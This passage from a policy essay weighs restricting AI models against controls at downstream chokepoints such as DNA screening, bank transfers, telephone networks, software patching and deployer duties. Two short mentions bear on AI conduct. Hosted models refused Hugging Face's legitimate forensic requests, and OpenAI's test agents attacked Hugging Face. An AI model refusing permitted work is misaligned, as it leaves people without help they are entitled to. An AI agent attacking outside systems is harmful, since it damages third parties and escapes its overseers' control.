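If a test finds a dangerous ability, a developer can still sell the model while limiting who gets that ability. In September 2026 OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests. It reserved the full cyber functions for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic does the same for biology, selling the same model under two names, Fable and the less restricted Mythos. Either company can widen access later or withdraw it from a customer who misuses it.

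Filters can also block people with good reasons to ask. After the July attack, Hugging Face wanted AI help with its forensic work, but hosted models blocked its requests. The company instead ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. Approving such customers in advance would help, but a company that has just been attacked may not have time to apply.

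Restricting access to a model works only until a rival company, or a developer that publishes its model's weights, offers an equal one with fewer limits. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking skills, and by longer on the hardest attacks. Criminals don't always wait for an equal model. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The delay is valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems, so a developer gains much less from restricting a model if it gives defenders no early access.

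### Should developers publish their weights?

The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. The AI Act lets the Commission order a company to recall a model from the market, but the company cannot delete copies people have already downloaded. If a serious danger comes to light after release, a developer that sells access can change the filters or switch the model off, while one that has published the weights can only warn people.

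This argument is much stronger for some models than for others. Holding back a model for six months deprives researchers and small companies of six months of use. The delay may be worth a lot if the model would be the first of its kind that anyone could download, but it gains little if an equally capable one is already free to download.

Gomes argues that restriction without a supervised alternative can make matters worse. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, and only about 30 have public cloud data centres with GPUs. Open weights give organisations elsewhere models they can adapt and run themselves. If governments remove that option, he expects people to turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips and suppliers that Western regulators don't reach. He cites an American case over at least $160 million of smuggled Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected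 or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

The evidence shows that people get around bans, but not that bans increase unsupervised use overall. The survey is about office workers using forbidden chatbots, and the smuggling case is about chips. A person who runs an open-weight model at home is already unsupervised, so moving from an American model to a Chinese one changes little. Gomes's argument applies better to hosted services, where a customer who is refused may download a model and escape the monitoring.

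He proposes putting the checks in the chips instead. New chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines, and slow down if they failed to report at regular intervals. He accepts that existing chips would still work for years without such checks. Small models that run on ordinary laptops would be even harder to cover.

Developers can also make a model safer before they publish it. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before releasing the weights in August 2026. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of recent models. Users may be able to train some of those abilities back in, but this takes more skill and effort than removing refusals.

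Both sides of the dispute have commercial interests. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies signed a letter defending open weights as good for competition. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed another, citing a survey in which nearly half of the founders who replied used open-weight models in their products. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the large companies backing such a letter have a business interest in open models. It also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI, which face cheaper Chinese competitors, were privately lobbying for restrictions. OpenAI later signed a letter against regulating open weights, however.

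### American policy on Chinese open-weight models

By early December 2026 the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models, though officials had discussed it for more than a year. The Commerce Department drafted rules in the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. In June 2026 a panel of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which bars companies from buying American technology without a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

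Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July revived the idea, and the White House reportedly favoured bans on particular models over a general one. In August, however, officials told American developers that the government's voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The government would therefore test models from the developers with the most restrictive release policies, but not the Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

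*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in October that the government had relied on measures narrower than an outright ban, such as barring the models from public procurement. A month later, Chinese developers still feared that Congress might make it illegal to download and run their models, according to *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh). In November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and a Singapore-based unit of Alibaba on the Entity List, citing the risk that they would divert chips (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). Alibaba denied diverting any.

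A ban would also be hard to define. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or one that a European company hosted. The Council recommends punishing what people do with a model.

The United States is putting more pressure on Chinese developers over computing power and distillation. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) may have to delay GLM-5.5 until 2027 because of the November rule on rented chips, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Such delays would slow the release of new open weights but would not make any existing model illegal. Both predictions come from unnamed sources, and officials may grant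 licences.

China may do more to restrict these models than the United States does. In October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and the draft could also restrict overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Alibaba has already released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones rest largely on Chinese releases, so if other developers follow Alibaba, those estimates will no longer be a good guide to the future.

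### The power of gatekeepers

Restricting access gives a few companies power over who can use a capability. A hospital that OpenAI or Anthropic refuses may never learn why, and the company may have commercial as well as safety reasons for refusing. A biotechnology firm with access to Mythos has an advantage over a competitor that has to use Fable.

Governments can also misuse this power or use it clumsily. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. Two weeks later Anthropic received limited permission to release Mythos 5, according to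 *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026). Because one company ran these closed models, they were easy to control, but a single order could also cut off every user at once.

Outside audits, such as those in Illinois's SB 315, can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and applied its access rules consistently. But an auditor that depends on the developer for its fee has a reason to be lenient, and a company can follow a weak safety framework perfectly. Audits would be more convincing if a public body chose the auditor and set the minimum standard.

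Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can see things that a yearly audit would miss, such as models that are not yet on sale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators might have noticed the problem with OpenAI's test agents before the agents reached Hugging Face. But these evaluators still depend on the company for access, and the company can drop a voluntary commitment. They would need a legal right to stay and to report what they find to a regulator.

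Auditors and evaluators give a refused customer no recourse. A regulator could provide it by requiring developers to publish their criteria for access to restricted versions, give reasons when they refuse, and let applicants appeal to someone outside the company. The order about nationality showed that the criteria would have to be things a developer can check, such as a laboratory's registration. Some reasons might have to stay secret so that attackers could not learn how to pass. The regulator could also require developers to review a restriction once an equally capable model was free to download, since by then the restriction would mostly burden people who follow the rules.

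## What can be controlled where AI is used?

Rules on developers do little to stop a scammer who runs a downloaded model on a rented chip. But the scammer still has to reach a victim and needs a bank account to receive the money. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that most control over AI belongs at the end of the supply chain, with the people and organisations that use it.

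### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or its ability to change the world around it. A model gains power when somebody connects it to a bank account, a power station or a hiring process. Whoever connects it can limit what it can access, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange.

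They also expect organisations to make these connections slowly. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences. The two researchers listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

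One argument against relying on the model to prevent misuse is that it lacks context. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from phishing, because only the customer's own software shows how the email will be used. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Some evidence since 2025 counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They wrote that risks arise mainly from deployment, but agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face. They also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which matters if people are to supervise AI. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. This is only mild evidence against the prediction,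 because people often give to charity willingly.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to sort the available measures. They take the spread of a capability as given and look for three places to reduce the damage, which they illustrate with a phishing attack on a company:

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier. The company can keep its employees' contact details private, and the state can prosecute offenders.
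- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff and let very few of them open sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards. If the company has planted misleading documents among its files, the thief's haul is worth less.

A government could take the drastic step of rerunning an election after AI-assisted manipulation, as several countries have done after finding serious irregularities. Bernardi and colleagues regard such adaptation as a complement to controls on models, much as flood defences complement cuts in carbon emissions. One of them, Heim, also helped write the case for governing AI through compute.

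### When one success is enough

Adaptation is least convincing when attacks are cheap and a single success would be a catastrophe. If a defence stops each attempt with probability b, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − b<sup>n</sup>

A defence that stops 99 percent of attempts has about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once over ten attempts and a 63 percent chance over a hundred. A bank can absorb one successful fraud in a hundred attempts, but one engineered epidemic might kill millions. Bernardi and colleagues accept that AI may create problems faster than society can respond, and that some of the damage could be permanent.

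The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of the argument about slow economic change but not the conclusion about danger. He argues that AI acquires abilities its developers did not foresee, which could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor grant that attackers need not wait for organisations to adopt AI, so their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

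They argue that restricting models delays access to their capabilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow closely behind closed ones. A longer delay would require licences for new models and perhaps limits on research. If society relied on such restrictions, one cheaper training method could leave it exposed. Biological attackers also face physical barriers, some of which governments can strengthen whatever happens to models.

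The arithmetic partly supports this reply. Two independent defences that each stop 90 percent of attempts together stop 99 percent, and three stop 99.9 percent. But defences often share a weakness, and an attacker who finds a way through can use it again. Upstream restrictions also help more than the reply suggests. If they cut the number of capable attackers from a hundred to ten, the chance of a disaster in the example falls from 63 percent to 10 percent. A government facing a catastrophic risk therefore has good reason to use both kinds of control.

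Many harmful plans that use AI still require a later physical or institutional step, which a few firms may control. These steps are chokepoints too, even though they are far downstream of chips. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise restrictions on models for depending on a single chokepoint, and say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. The claim about bottlenecks is true of a file of weights, but not necessarily of the steps a harmful plan requires afterwards.

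### Screening orders for DNA

Most biologists buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which make it to a sequence the customer sends. The supplier's software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Gammack, who heads one such company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the software finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

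The burden on honest customers is fairly light. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, the software flags 1 percent, and each flag takes two hours to resolve. Resolving them all would take 2,000 hours, or about one full-time employee, and the other 99 percent of orders would go ahead without delay. But the cost still matters in a competitive market. Gammack complains that a rival may win the sale by skipping the checks, and describes the industry's shared protocol as largely an honour system.

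Tests have found weaknesses in both how DNA suppliers handle orders and the software used to screen them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled test orders that should have prompted questions. A team led by Microsoft researchers showed in *Science* in 2025 that screening software missed many harmful proteins that AI had redesigned on a computer. The updated software caught about 97 percent of the versions judged most likely to work. Stricter enforcement can deal with careless suppliers, but screening databases will need regular updates as design tools improve.

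On 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the president's deadline, the United States tightened its rules on synthetic DNA and RNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy these materials from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a genetic sequence), verify its customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. Suppliers previously vouched for their own screening systems, but NIST will now test those systems by trying to get past them.

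The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. Customers could otherwise use these instead of ordering from suppliers, which would weaken the chokepoint. The machines will have to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

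The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has no new duty to screen anyone. This exemption is a serious weakness because somebody planning an attack with private money could look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Congress could remove the exemption. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill under which the Commerce Department would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. NTI wants lawmakers to merge the bill with a similar House bill and to cover every supplier, reseller and machine maker in the American market.

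Suppliers in other countries could still weaken the American rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that access to American buyers may do more than diplomacy to spread screening, because foreign suppliers will want to keep those customers. That incentive is strong for large exporters but has little effect on a small firm that sells only at home.

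### Banks and telephone networks

Fraud has to pass through a communications network and then a payment system. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most customers who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer. The victim's bank and the receiving bank split the cost equally, so both have a reason to look for accounts that criminals use. Banks in Britain and the European Union also check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account, which works just as well when the fraudster uses a cloned voice.

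The results so far are mixed. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, recorded 20 percent fewer cases of this fraud in 2024 than in 2023, but losses fell only 2 percent, to £451 million. The refund rule applied for less than three months of that year, so it can't explain much of the change. In the first half of 2025, cases fell another 8 percent compared with a year earlier, while losses rose 12 percent. Banks may have become better at stopping small frauds than large ones. Some honest customers now wait longer for their payments to go through, because a bank can hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. Criminals can ask for cryptocurrency or a transfer abroad, neither of which the refund rule covers.

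American telephone companies use STIR/SHAKEN to discourage callers from faking their numbers. The company where a call begins attaches a digital signature to vouch for the caller's right to use the number, and the company that delivers the call checks it. The signature does not show whether the caller is honest or the voice is real. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. Lingo Telecom had given the calls the highest level of assurance, and later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty.

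Large American companies had to adopt the system by mid-2021, yet the number of automated calls barely changed. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated 50.5 billion calls in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. Those totals include lawful calls such as appointment reminders, so they measure fraud poorly, but they show no sign of a large effect.

Singapore had more success with text messages after it created a register of organisations allowed to appear by name as the sender. Its regulator reported that scams by text fell 64 percent between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. Total scam cases still rose by nearly half in 2023, as criminals found victims through social media and messaging apps. Controls on one network can be effective and still do little to reduce fraud overall if criminals can use another.

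### Repairing software before an attack

An attacker can exploit a software flaw only on machines that still have it. The software's maker can write a patch to fix it, but each organisation has to install the patch. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to patch half of the flaws that attackers were known to use, and still had about 8 percent unpatched after a year.

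If patching continued at the rate of the first 55 days, the share still unpatched after t days would be

0.5<sup>t/55</sup>

which gives 22 percent after four months and 7 percent after seven. Those are the two ends of AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. The seven-month figure is too optimistic, since Verizon found more than that unpatched after a full year. Even so, a lead of a few months could let defenders fix most of the known flaws before attackers have an equally capable model.

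This is the best argument for releasing a new hacking model only to defenders at first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Narayanan and Kapoor call the project important but insufficient. Schools, hospitals and small public agencies often lack the staff to act on what such a model finds. The pair therefore propose public funding for AI-assisted security tests of these organisations' systems, and rewards for people who report flaws in them.

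Past experience gives some reason to hope that defenders will gain more than attackers. For years, automated tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders could use them with fuller access to their own systems. The change still brought disruption, and Narayanan and Kapoor recall that teenagers could once bring down leading shopping and search sites. AI may also shorten the time defenders have to install a patch after its release, because the patch reveals where the flaw was, and the test on Chrome showed that the best models can often turn a known flaw into a working attack.

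Binding deadlines seem to speed up patching. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to patch flaws that attackers were already using, usually within two weeks. CISA reported in 2023 that the share of these flaws left open for 45 days or more had dropped 72 percent at those agencies, compared with 31 percent among local governments and infrastructure operators, which the order did not bind. The groups also differ in money and staff, so the deadline may not explain the whole gap.

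A two-week patching deadline would be hard for a power or water company to meet. Thapa and colleagues point out that these companies run old equipment continuously and have few opportunities to test a change. An operator that cannot stop a control system to patch it has to isolate it from other networks, and isolation may be the better use of its money.

### Duties on organisations that use AI

Organisations that use AI can also cause harm by accident, and the law can put duties directly on them. The European Union's AI Act calls these organisations deployers and lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and parts of policing. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its automatic records for at least six months, and tell the supplier about serious incidents. Public bodies and some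 private firms must also assess how these systems will affect people's rights before using them.

A failed hospital tool shows why duties of this kind are useful. Epic, an American maker of medical-records software, sold a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the program seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones doctors had already noticed. Any hospital that compared the alerts with its patients' records could have found the problem without seeing the program's code.

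Most of these duties were due to apply to European deployers from August 2026, but a law that came into force in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready, so the delay spares them from guessing what compliance means, but it also leaves people with less protection while adoption is rapid.

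Narayanan and Kapoor object to labelling whole fields as high-risk, because an insurer may use AI both to refuse claims and to read scanned forms. The Act partly addresses this by exempting systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. For more powerful systems, Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which the operator gives the AI only the permissions it needs, requires a person to approve consequential actions, and keeps a way to reverse them. Operators can do all this without waiting for 2027, but none of it will stop criminals, who won't comply.

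### The problem of many hands

Suppose a hospital buys an AI program for sorting emergency patients from a small firm, which rents its model from a developer through a cloud provider. The hospital can't inspect the model. The developer sees the requests but doesn't learn what happened to the patients. If the developer updates the model, the program's advice may change even though neither the firm nor the hospital has changed anything. If a patient dies, each organisation can plausibly blame another.

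In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each organisation can see. A company usually knows its own suppliers and customers but little about anyone beyond them. Cen and colleagues hope that mapping these relationships will show regulators where to intervene. A map would help identify who was involved in a harm, but not settle who should have prevented it. Thapa and colleagues worry that the same uncertainty could delay the response to an emergency while an infrastructure operator and its AI supplier work out who is responsible for it.

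The law can reduce the problem by assigning responsibility in advance. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. If defective software injures someone, the victim can claim full compensation from any company liable for the defect, and the liable companies then divide the cost among themselves. The rules cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, so they don't help someone denied a job by a biased hiring program.

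Singapore has divided certain phishing losses differently since December 2024. The bank pays if it neglected its security duties. If the bank met its duties but the phone company did not, the phone company pays, and if both met their duties, the victim bears the loss. This gives the phone company a financial reason to prevent fraud, which the British scheme does not. But victims fare better under the British scheme because they usually get their money back without anyone having to prove negligence.

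### Comparing the gates

| Gate | Who has to act | Can an offender avoid it? | Cost to lawful users | Speed of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA orders | Dozens of suppliers, and makers of benchtop machines | Yes, if some suppliers do not screen | Questions about a few orders | October 2027 for federally funded American buyers |
| Bank transfers | Around 1,500 payment firms in Britain | Partly, through cryptocurrency or foreign accounts | Some delayed payments | British refund rule in force since 2024 |
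| Telephone networks | Thousands of companies in the United States | Easily, through messaging apps or a careless phone company | Small for most callers | Large American companies since 2021 |
| Software patches | Software makers, and every organisation that uses their products | Only by finding an unpatched machine or an unknown flaw | Testing and downtime | Weeks to more than a year per flaw |
| Deployer duties | Every organisation with a high-risk use | Yes, by ignoring them | Staff time and records | December 2027 and August 2028 in the European Union |

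DNA screening is the most attractive candidate for a strict, universal rule because governments would have relatively few companies to supervise, honest customers would lose little, and the harm it aims to prevent is the hardest to remedy afterwards. Telephone checks are easier to avoid, so they need support from banks and online platforms. Patching protects against both human and AI attackers, but no regulator can supervise every machine, and the organisations with the fewest staff will probably remain the easiest targets.

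The main obstacle to building these defences may be political. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their approach needs legislation, money and cooperation among many public bodies, which the American government has struggled to provide. A president can restrict an AI company with a single order, whereas protecting thousands of hospitals takes years of funding. Even the new DNA policy makes NIST's work "subject to the availability of funding", and a later administration can revise it.
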